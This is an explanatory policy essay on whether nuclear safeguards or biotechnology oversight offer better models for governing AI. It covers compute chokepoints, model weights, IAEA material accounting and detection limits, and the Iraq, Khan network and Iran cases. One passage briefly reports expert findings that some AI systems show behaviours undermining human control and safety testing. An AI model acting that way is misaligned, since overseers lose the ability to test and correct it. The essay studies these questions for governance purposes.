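# Nuclear and biotechnology precedents for governing dual-use AI hazards

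## The two precedents and the question they raise about AI

Dual-use technologies can be used for both good and serious harm. Nuclear physics led to power stations and bombs. Biotechnology is used to make vaccines and could also be used to make a pathogen more dangerous. Governments have spent decades trying to keep the benefits of both technologies while preventing the harm. Nuclear control relies on counting a scarce physical material. Control of biotechnology relies mostly on norms, funding rules and laboratory review, because many people already have the knowledge. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem, and people who write about its governance borrow from both histories. Which history they should borrow from depends on whether a government can stop a dangerous use of AI by controlling something physical, or can only govern people who already have the knowledge.

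*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, Acton and Lin, 2016) sets out several meanings of "dual-use". In European and American export rules, the term covers goods with both civil and military uses, which suits nuclear equipment well enough. In 2004 the US National Academy of Sciences used it for biology that benefits people but that terrorists could misuse. Researchers at the University of Maryland also included research that does harm by accident. The widest of these meanings fits AI best, since an AI system might cause serious damage that nobody intended.

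A chokepoint is an input that a dangerous activity needs and that few suppliers control. Verification means that someone other than the party bound by a rule or treaty checks whether that party is complying. In practice the two often go together, because inspectors need something to count and can count the input.

### What each technology needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium able to sustain the weapon's chain reaction), the industrial plant to produce it, and a working design. The material is the hardest to obtain. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the 2016 volume, counted only 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Fewer than ten countries supplied that technology and nuclear reactors. Work with nuclear material also leaves detectable traces, whereas work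 on a bomb's other components has no obvious signature. Designs are harder to contain than material. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research institute RAND, points out that nobody could undo a failure to protect nuclear secrets. Governments therefore concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems such as missiles, which they could watch.

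Work on a dangerous pathogen requires a laboratory, people with the right skills, and either the organism or its genetic sequence and the means to build it. None of these is as scarce as plutonium. When Harris wrote, the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Hospitals, farms and drug companies have legitimate uses for much of this, and synthetic biology keeps increasing the number of possible threats and of people able to work on them. Harris also noted that producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively is much more difficult than most people believe, which accounts of biological risk often leave out. That difficulty protects the public, but governments cannot secure or inventory it as they can plutonium.

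Building an AI model requires chips, data, algorithms and specialised staff. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and most expensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. These strengths, called the model's weights, are numbers that a computer stores like any other data.

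Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power to run them can use the model without repeating the training. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, without the shortfall in the owner's accounts that a theft of plutonium would create. Developers also deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which the developer cannot recall. Users can strip out these models' safeguards more easily and run them where nobody is monitoring. Even when a developer keeps its weights secret, others can reproduce some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's outputs.

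An AI model resembles each precedent at a different stage of its life. Before and during training, it depends on a large, expensive and visible industrial installation, comparable to an enrichment plant. Afterwards it is information, and can spread much as a published gene sequence does. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares the computing clusters used for the most advanced models with missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and with biotechnology, which is none of these. He finds that frontier computing "sits uneasily between the cases". The timing of detection therefore matters. Daley argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they have learned of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

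### Which hazard a control is for

"AI risk" covers several hazards with different culprits, and a precedent that helps with one may be useless for another.

The most familiar hazard is misuse by individuals or small groups, such as using a model to plan a biological attack or break into computer systems. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in April 2026 that advances in tasks such as pathogen design are reducing the expertise that biological misuse requires. This warning is expert judgement and does not measure how far a given person would get, but the spread of capable models makes it hard to dismiss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety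 Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, between 3 and 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and links them to many incidents of misuse.

Nuclear history has limited relevance here. Harris judged that a deliverable nuclear weapon requires a dedicated national programme, so the central task of nuclear control was to restrain governments. Measures against nuclear terrorism also benefit from the small number of places that hold the material. Biological policy has had to deal with thousands of laboratories and the individuals inside them from the start.

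Governments might seek military advantage from AI or race a rival to build a more powerful system. The nuclear record offers useful precedents for these cases, including treaties, inspections, and deterrence by the threat of retaliation. However, Harris and her co-authors observe that deterrence is much weaker when the victim cannot identify the attacker, as is often the case with biological and computer attacks. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting its vulnerability to the other. But a government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring that might endanger that lead.

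AI systems that act outside their developers' control are also a hazard, even when no spy, terrorist or rival government is involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for the extreme case in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but its evidence stopped before December 2025. By August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* described capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. This challenge falls well short of the extreme case, but it makes the report's earlier judgement less reassuring.

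An AI system can be dangerous even when its operator is honest. The closest precedent for this hazard is laboratory biosafety, which aims to contain organisms that might escape even though no one in the lab wants them to. Nuclear safeguards offer little guidance here because they use international accounting and inspection to detect governments that secretly divert material. A limit on training could still help, since it would apply to a dangerous system whatever its builders intended.

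### A conditional answer

Vermeer compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that none of them fits as a whole and that the right model depends on how AI develops. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he thinks the history of genetic engineering is a better guide. Researchers in that field warned of the risks themselves, and trusted bodies such as the US National Academies helped turn their shared norms into guidelines. He recommends light, largely private governance like the internet's for AI that poses little risk.

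Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He also warns that physical controls could become ineffective if people become able to create dangerous models on general-purpose hardware.

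Vermeer's scenarios sensibly separate expensive AI from accessible AI, but they leave unresolved the hardest case, in which one model is both. A model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and then, after a leak or an open release, cost a new user almost nothing to obtain. A government that chose the nuclear approach because training is expensive would still need a plan for what to do once the weights were available.

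The fallback precedent, genetic engineering, has problems too. In Vermeer's comparison, it has controllable physical assets because the work nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, and existing laws govern both. The researchers who first agreed to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different sources) were a fairly small community that broadly agreed on the risks. AI developers have no such agreement. Vermeer notes that even many signatories of a 2023 public letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it. He also classes genetic engineering as not dual-use. That label describes policy in the mid-1970s, when scientists worried mainly about accidents, and it looks odd beside present worries about engineered pathogens.

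### The pull of the nuclear comparison

Writing about AI governance often draws on the nuclear comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Some study the early years of atomic research, when physicists foresaw the bomb. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, international institutions (including calls for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA), or safety regulation within one country. Hatz selected only works that use the nuclear comparison, so her count shows that this literature is substantial but not that nuclear comparisons outnumber biological ones. She concludes that nuclear models appear dominant, especially in proposals about global catastrophe and international security, while the European Union's AI Act borrows from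 product safety law.

Critics of the comparison can point to several differences. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has settled the question. Disagreement of this kind predates AI. In its preface to the 2016 volume, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote that there was general international agreement on restricting access to nuclear weapons technology but no such consensus on biotechnology, where many scientists opposed limits on access to research.

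Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two things differ. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, and it makes ambitious proposals thinkable because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. Working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify copying a nuclear institution, which would require evidence that the conditions behind its success also hold for AI.

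Scarcity is the condition that gets most of the attention, but it is probably not enough. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examined how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use for 24 military technologies, and how deeply each technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. A treaty needs more inspection when the uses look alike, but when the technology is deeply embedded, inspectors are likely to see military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty.

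Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and a US intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments still accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear sites are fairly isolated and inspectors learn little there about anything else. Since the 1950s, civilian and military uses of biotechnology have been just as hard to tell apart, but biotechnology has been far more embedded in civilian life, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no verification procedures. Vaynman and Volpe rate the biological case as only moderate support for their theory, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate.

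If they are even roughly right, a shortage of chips would not solve the problem of inspections exposing secrets in AI. Daley notes that one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a single training run could learn how a company organises its most valuable process, or how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. In that respect a data centre is more like a biotechnology plant than an enrichment hall, even if only a few companies make its chips.

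Comparing cases therefore requires asking more than whether a vital ingredient was rare. What did the authorities control: a material, a machine, an experiment, a sale or a piece of information? Was it scarce, and could an outsider detect it? Could anyone tell harmful use from harmless use, and what other secrets would that reveal? Who did the checking, and how far did they depend on the people they were checking? What did the controls fail to stop, and why?

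## Fissile material and IAEA safeguards

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a committee serving the US Secretary of State asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb. Their work is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and the committee's head, Dean Acheson.

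Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, thought secrecy would give little lasting protection because competent scientists around the world already knew the principal findings. They considered uranium a firmer basis for control because it is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Thorium is slightly more abundant but needs uranium to start the process. They observed that control would be vastly harder if people could make bombs from clay or iron.

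The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that no later discovery would end the dependence on uranium. It also expressed doubt that anyone would soon reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States exploded a hydrogen device only six years later, but that device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so nuclear weapons still depended on uranium.

### From international ownership to inspection

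The consultants saw problems with relying on inspectors to count uranium. Peaceful and military work shared many of the same steps, so a country could keep a promise to do only peaceful work for years and then break it quickly. Inspectors would have to know as much about the technology as the people they were inspecting. A single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work, and they expected every country to resent inspection as an accusation of bad faith.

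The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out the dangerous activities, including the production of fissile material, while governments and private firms remained free to do safer work, such as research. This would have made inspection much simpler, because any enrichment plant run by a country would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

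The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and would not give up its veto. It rejected the Baruch Plan, and nuclear plants remained under national control.

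The eventual system relies on the kind of inspection the consultants had thought inadequate. The IAEA began work in 1957 with the tasks of promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and limiting military ones. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the agency most of its present inspection work.

The treaty is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, now Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament and not to help others acquire the bomb. All other members promised never to acquire it and to accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology. A 2015 Security Council resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT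 Briefing Book 2026* (2026), restates that members may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination".

That right made the treaty acceptable to countries without nuclear weapons, but it also let them build the plants that the 1946 report had wanted to place under international management. An enrichment plant is legal if its owner declares it and uses it peacefully, so inspectors have to establish what happens to the material inside.

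### How safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they do not apply to ore in a mine. The agreement also lets a government withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as a submarine reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

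The process starts when the government declares its nuclear material and describes each facility, including its layout, equipment and expected flow of material. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a government should send preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors then compare the building with the description and return throughout the facility's life to check for changes, because an undeclared pipe or outlet could make all later measurements worthless.

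The agency next divides the facility into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and take stock of what is inside. The operator keeps an account for each area. A country may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then rely on measurements at the edges of that area, which partly addresses the concern that inspection reveals too much.

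How nuclear material is measured depends on its form. At most reactors, the fuel consists of separate assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. Liquids, powders and gases are harder to account for. An operator weighs a container or measures the volume of a tank, then sends a sample to a laboratory to find out how much uranium or plutonium the sample contains. In one laboratory method, analysts add a known amount of a rare isotope to the sample and work out the quantity of plutonium from the ratio between the added isotope and the plutonium already there. Inspectors can also measure plutonium by the heat it gives off, without opening the container.

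Operators record every transfer of nuclear material and take a full inventory, usually about once a year. The government sends these accounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records against the material and take their own measurements. The agency also compares shipments with receipts. If one plant records sending 100 kg and the next measures 95 kg, somebody has to explain the missing 5 kg.

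Inspectors do most of this work during routine inspections. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* also describes ad hoc inspections, which check a country's first report and later changes to it, and special inspections, which the agency can seek when the government's information is inadequate. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record activity around the material.

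The IAEA designs its safeguards on the assumption that the operator may be helping to deceive the inspectors. Its list of possible tricks includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies, tampering with cameras, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. An operator can also hide a theft within normal measurement error, which is the hardest trick to counter because it may leave no false object or broken seal to find.

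If inspectors find a serious problem, the Director General reports it to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The board has 35 members, 13 of them from countries with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, may impose sanctions or authorise force. The five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto a response, a power Baruch had wanted to remove.

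### Quantities and deadlines

The IAEA sets its inspection goals using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This figure allows for material lost in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, and it aims to detect a diversion within a fixed time.

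| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
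| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The deadlines for the most dangerous materials look too long. The IAEA (2025) restated the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium in a letter to Iran, but a government that started with metal might finish the bomb's uranium parts in ten days. The estimates assume that the government already has a conversion plant and has built and tested the bomb's other components, and they exclude the time for transport and final assembly. A less prepared government would take longer, but inspectors cannot count on that, since a careful planner would finish these preparations before touching the declared material.

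The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, compared with the IAEA's 8 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's main values for uranium have not changed since 1980. Moore estimates that lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, at great cost to an agency he calls chronically underfunded. The 8 kg figure is therefore partly a financial and political decision, and someone could divert enough plutonium for a bomb while staying below it.

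### A plutonium plant and its missing material

The central calculation in safeguards is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 120 kg at the end. If the stocktaking finds 118 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. In a facility that holds only separate, countable items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, the difference is almost never zero, even when everyone is honest, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and filters.

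The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's standard figure for the uncertainty of a material balance at this type of plant is 1%. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so material accounting alone cannot exclude a loss of that size.

The 1% is a standard deviation, which measures how widely results scatter when no material has been taken. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no theft would still report a gain or loss of more than 80 kg in roughly one year out of three, so the agency could not treat each of these as a theft. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, it would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. Under that rule, a government that removed 80 kg over the year would trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the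 time. The theft of a single significant quantity would trigger it about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is taken. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

More frequent accounting makes sudden thefts somewhat easier to detect. In one month, the same plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg, which is below a sudden loss of 8 kg, although material inside the pipes and tanks adds further errors. But someone who removed two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still have 8 kg after a year. If the monthly errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the uncertainty over the year would fall to about 23 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. If they came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would all be in the same direction and add up to 80 kg again.

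Specialists have known about this for decades. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the limits of safeguards at such plants in a 1990 paper. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* draws on Miller's paper and recommends that the IAEA not let newer, country-wide methods distract it from improving basic accounting at declared plants. The recommendation is sensible, but better instruments could not close the whole gap, because measurements would have to become ten times as accurate to bring the annual uncertainty in the example down to one significant quantity.

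Containment and surveillance cover part of what accounting misses. Containment means the walls, vessels and seals that restrict where material can go, and surveillance means watching the routes that remain. The 80 kg in the example is statistical uncertainty about a total, and anyone exploiting it would still have to carry plutonium out of a heavily shielded building, past cameras and radiation detectors. Inspectors have also checked the building against its plans, so a diverter would have to use a route they missed or defeat the monitoring equipment.

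Seals also save work because inspectors who have measured and sealed a container's contents need only confirm later that the seal is intact and genuine. They also rely on a seal for the fuel inside a running reactor until the operator next opens the core. Seals are useful after an interruption in inspections too. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that inspectors returning to Iran would first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing.

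Unlike weighing, these measures do not show how much plutonium is in the plant. A camera shows only that nobody used a particular door, and a seal shows only that nobody opened a particular container. The agency's conclusion therefore depends on a combination of imperfect checks, and an outsider will find it harder to state the chance of detection than the accounting figures alone would suggest.

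### Why civil enrichment is most of the way to a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. The gap between these percentages overstates the work needed to turn reactor fuel into weapons material.

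Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The calculation uses a value function, in which x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, with each one multiplied by its mass. The waste, known as tails, still contains some uranium-235, here 0.3%. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium then requires 218.2 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives:

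(1 × 1.758) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 separative work units

If the plant first enriches uranium to 5%, each kilogram takes about 7.2 units. The plant needs 20.8 kg of this to make one kilogram of 90% uranium, if the second stage returns its waste at the natural concentration for reuse. It has therefore done about 150 of the 193 units of work by the time it reaches 5%.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
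|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 20.8 kg | 150 units | 78% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 units | 92% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and there is far more of it to remove at the start. The middle column shows that the plant has already reduced 218 kg to about 21 kg by the time it reaches 5%. The exact share of the work done by that point depends on how the operator runs the second stage. If that stage also strips its waste down to 0.3%, it needs only 19.1 kg of 5% uranium, and making that takes about 137 units, or 71% of the total. In either case, most of the work needed for the military product is done once the plant has made the civil one.

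A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Producing it takes about 5,360 separative work units from natural uranium, but only about 1,200 from roughly 580 kg of uranium already enriched to 5%. A plant that produces 20 tonnes of 5% uranium a year performs about 144,000 units, so in principle it could do the remaining work in three days. In practice, a plant arranged to make reactor fuel cannot simply keep enriching to 90%. Its operators would have to reconnect the machines or pass the uranium through several times, and inspectors might notice either. However, the delay comes from how the machines are connected, and a government could prepare for that.

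The calculation also casts some doubt on the agency's figure for low-enriched uranium. A significant quantity contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which means 1,500 kg of uranium at 5% enrichment. The bomb in the example needed well under half as much. The example ignores losses, so it understates how much uranium a bomb-maker would need, but the gap is large. A longer deadline for low-enriched uranium makes most sense in a country with no enrichment plant. Where a plant exists, inspectors have to watch it as closely as the stock, by sampling the uranium, wiping surfaces for traces of higher enrichment and visiting at short notice.

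### How much the agency checks

In 2025, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, covering more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the number of countries at 191 and reports nearly 3,000 field verifications that year, with nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked.

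Safeguards require few inspectors in the field. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, an average of about 38 inspectors worldwide on any given day. The consultants of 1946 had wanted 300 for one plant. Cameras and seals explain part of the difference. The agency also has a narrower task than the consultants had in mind, since its routine work tracks declared material and not every scientist who might work on a bomb.

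The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. In its review of 2025, it found that all nuclear material in 75 countries remained in peaceful use. For 63 others, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material. All 138 of these countries had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared programmes. Another 32 countries had no such protocol, and the agency's conclusion for them also covered only declared material. The agency drew no conclusion for 11 countries with little or no nuclear activity, because their old agreements restrict it too much.

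The five recognised nuclear powers volunteer certain facilities for inspection and may withdraw material from them. India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items. Inspectors therefore learn very little about existing arsenals.

The agency also cannot force entry to a site. In a joint statement reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments said that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material in Iran that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Earlier accounting shows how much material is in question, but not where the uranium is now.

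### The physical facts behind the system

Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because of several facts about the material that don't depend on any treaty. Uranium is fairly common, but almost no plutonium and no highly enriched uranium occur in nature. A small number of plants produce both, so every legitimate kilogram has a recorded origin.

Uranium and plutonium also emit radiation with characteristic energies, so inspectors can often use an instrument to identify what is in a container without opening it. Tiny particles on a wall or a glove can reveal what a plant has processed. The radiation is easier to detect at close range, and shielding can hide highly enriched uranium from a detector a short distance away. Radiation therefore helps an inspector inside a building much more than one searching a country.

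The size of nuclear facilities has also made them easier to detect, though less than it once did. The diffusion plants that enriched uranium in the 1940s were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Modern enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which need much less space and power and are easier to conceal. Reprocessing plants still require thick shielding and remote handling because used fuel is intensely radioactive.

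The amount of material needed for a bomb changes very little over time. Skilled designers need less material than beginners, which is one reason to question the 8 kg figure for plutonium. But the properties of the nucleus set a minimum, and no advance in method will let anyone build a nuclear weapon from a few grams. The IAEA has therefore been able to use almost the same thresholds for more than 40 years, whereas a limit on the computing power used to train AI would become less effective as training methods improved.

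## Iraq, the Khan network and Iran: how nuclear capability spread

IAEA safeguards track the nuclear material a government has declared. In the 1980s Iraq declared its reactor fuel and let inspectors count it while running a secret weapons programme.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. By the 1980s, inspectors were visiting its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year, and they found the fuel accounted for. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to surrender its weapons programmes as a condition of the ceasefire. The Council sent in IAEA teams with the right to go anywhere in the country.

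Inspectors uncovered an Iraqi programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors did not routinely enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. Iraq had also built enrichment plants at other sites and was working on a weapon design. Iraqi officials gave up the evidence reluctantly. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment away. In September, officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the programme.

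The inspectors' accounts of the declared fuel had been accurate. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel between inspections, but the war interrupted it. The larger failure was that the agency had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but hardly checked whether it was complete. It could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed grounds for suspicion and had few sources besides the government it was inspecting.

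Besides the Iraqi case, the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, according to an account in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The first reform changed when governments had to report new facilities. Under the old rule, a government normally had to describe a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build almost an entire plant before telling anyone. The current rule, known as modified Code 3.1, dates from 1992 and requires notice as soon as a government decides to build.

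The Additional Protocol, whose standard text the board approved in 1997, went further. A government that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, exports of that equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings, sometimes at two hours' notice if they are already there, and can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The government may hide commercially sensitive details as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

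These powers would have helped at Tuwaitha, where the secret buildings stood close to the declared ones. They would have helped less at a remote plant with no known link to nuclear work, because inspectors would still have needed a tip, a satellite photograph or evidence of a suspicious purchase to find it. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it, or apply it for a while and then stop.

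### The Khan network

Iraq had bought much of its equipment from foreign companies. Governments that exported nuclear technology had been tightening their rules since India's 1974 nuclear test. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their policies. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended its controls to dual-use equipment.

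Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found ways around such rules. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a company that did research for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment firm. He returned to Pakistan in the mid-1970s with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistan could not openly buy an enrichment plant, so its agents bought components separately, often through front companies. Many sellers were European firms whose governments did not restrict the individual items or did not recognise what they were for.

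From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received documents on a weapon design. Khan's intermediaries offered help to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap. For the Libyan order, a businessman in Dubai arranged for a Malaysian factory to make parts, while engineers and traders in several other countries supplied the rest. The Malaysian company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

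British and American intelligence services exposed the network after following it for years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship bound for Libya diverted to an Italian port, where officials found containers of centrifuge parts. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and handed over equipment and records that identified its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him and refused to let foreign investigators question him, so how much the country's military leaders knew is still disputed.

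Nuclear material accounting could not have caught the Khan network's trade in centrifuge parts, because the parts contain no uranium. Customs officers in any one country saw an ordinary shipment of metal components, and nobody was responsible for reviewing the shipments together. In April 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports of such goods and to outlaw help for private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each government still enforces these rules itself.

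Robichaud thinks export controls and other barriers "held up surprisingly well" against Khan. That is fair if we count only finished bombs. Libya spent years buying equipment and never had a working enrichment plant, partly because it lacked people with the skill to build one. But Iran's enrichment programme began with designs and parts from Khan's network, and Iran later learned to make centrifuges itself.

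### Iran's 2015 agreement and how inspectors lost track

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Years of sanctions and negotiation led to Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep only a small stock of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

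The agreement's other inspection terms went well beyond ordinary safeguards and addressed the weakness that Iraq had exploited. The IAEA could monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, a fixed procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. A secret enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have had to divert both from monitored supply chains or build secret ones.

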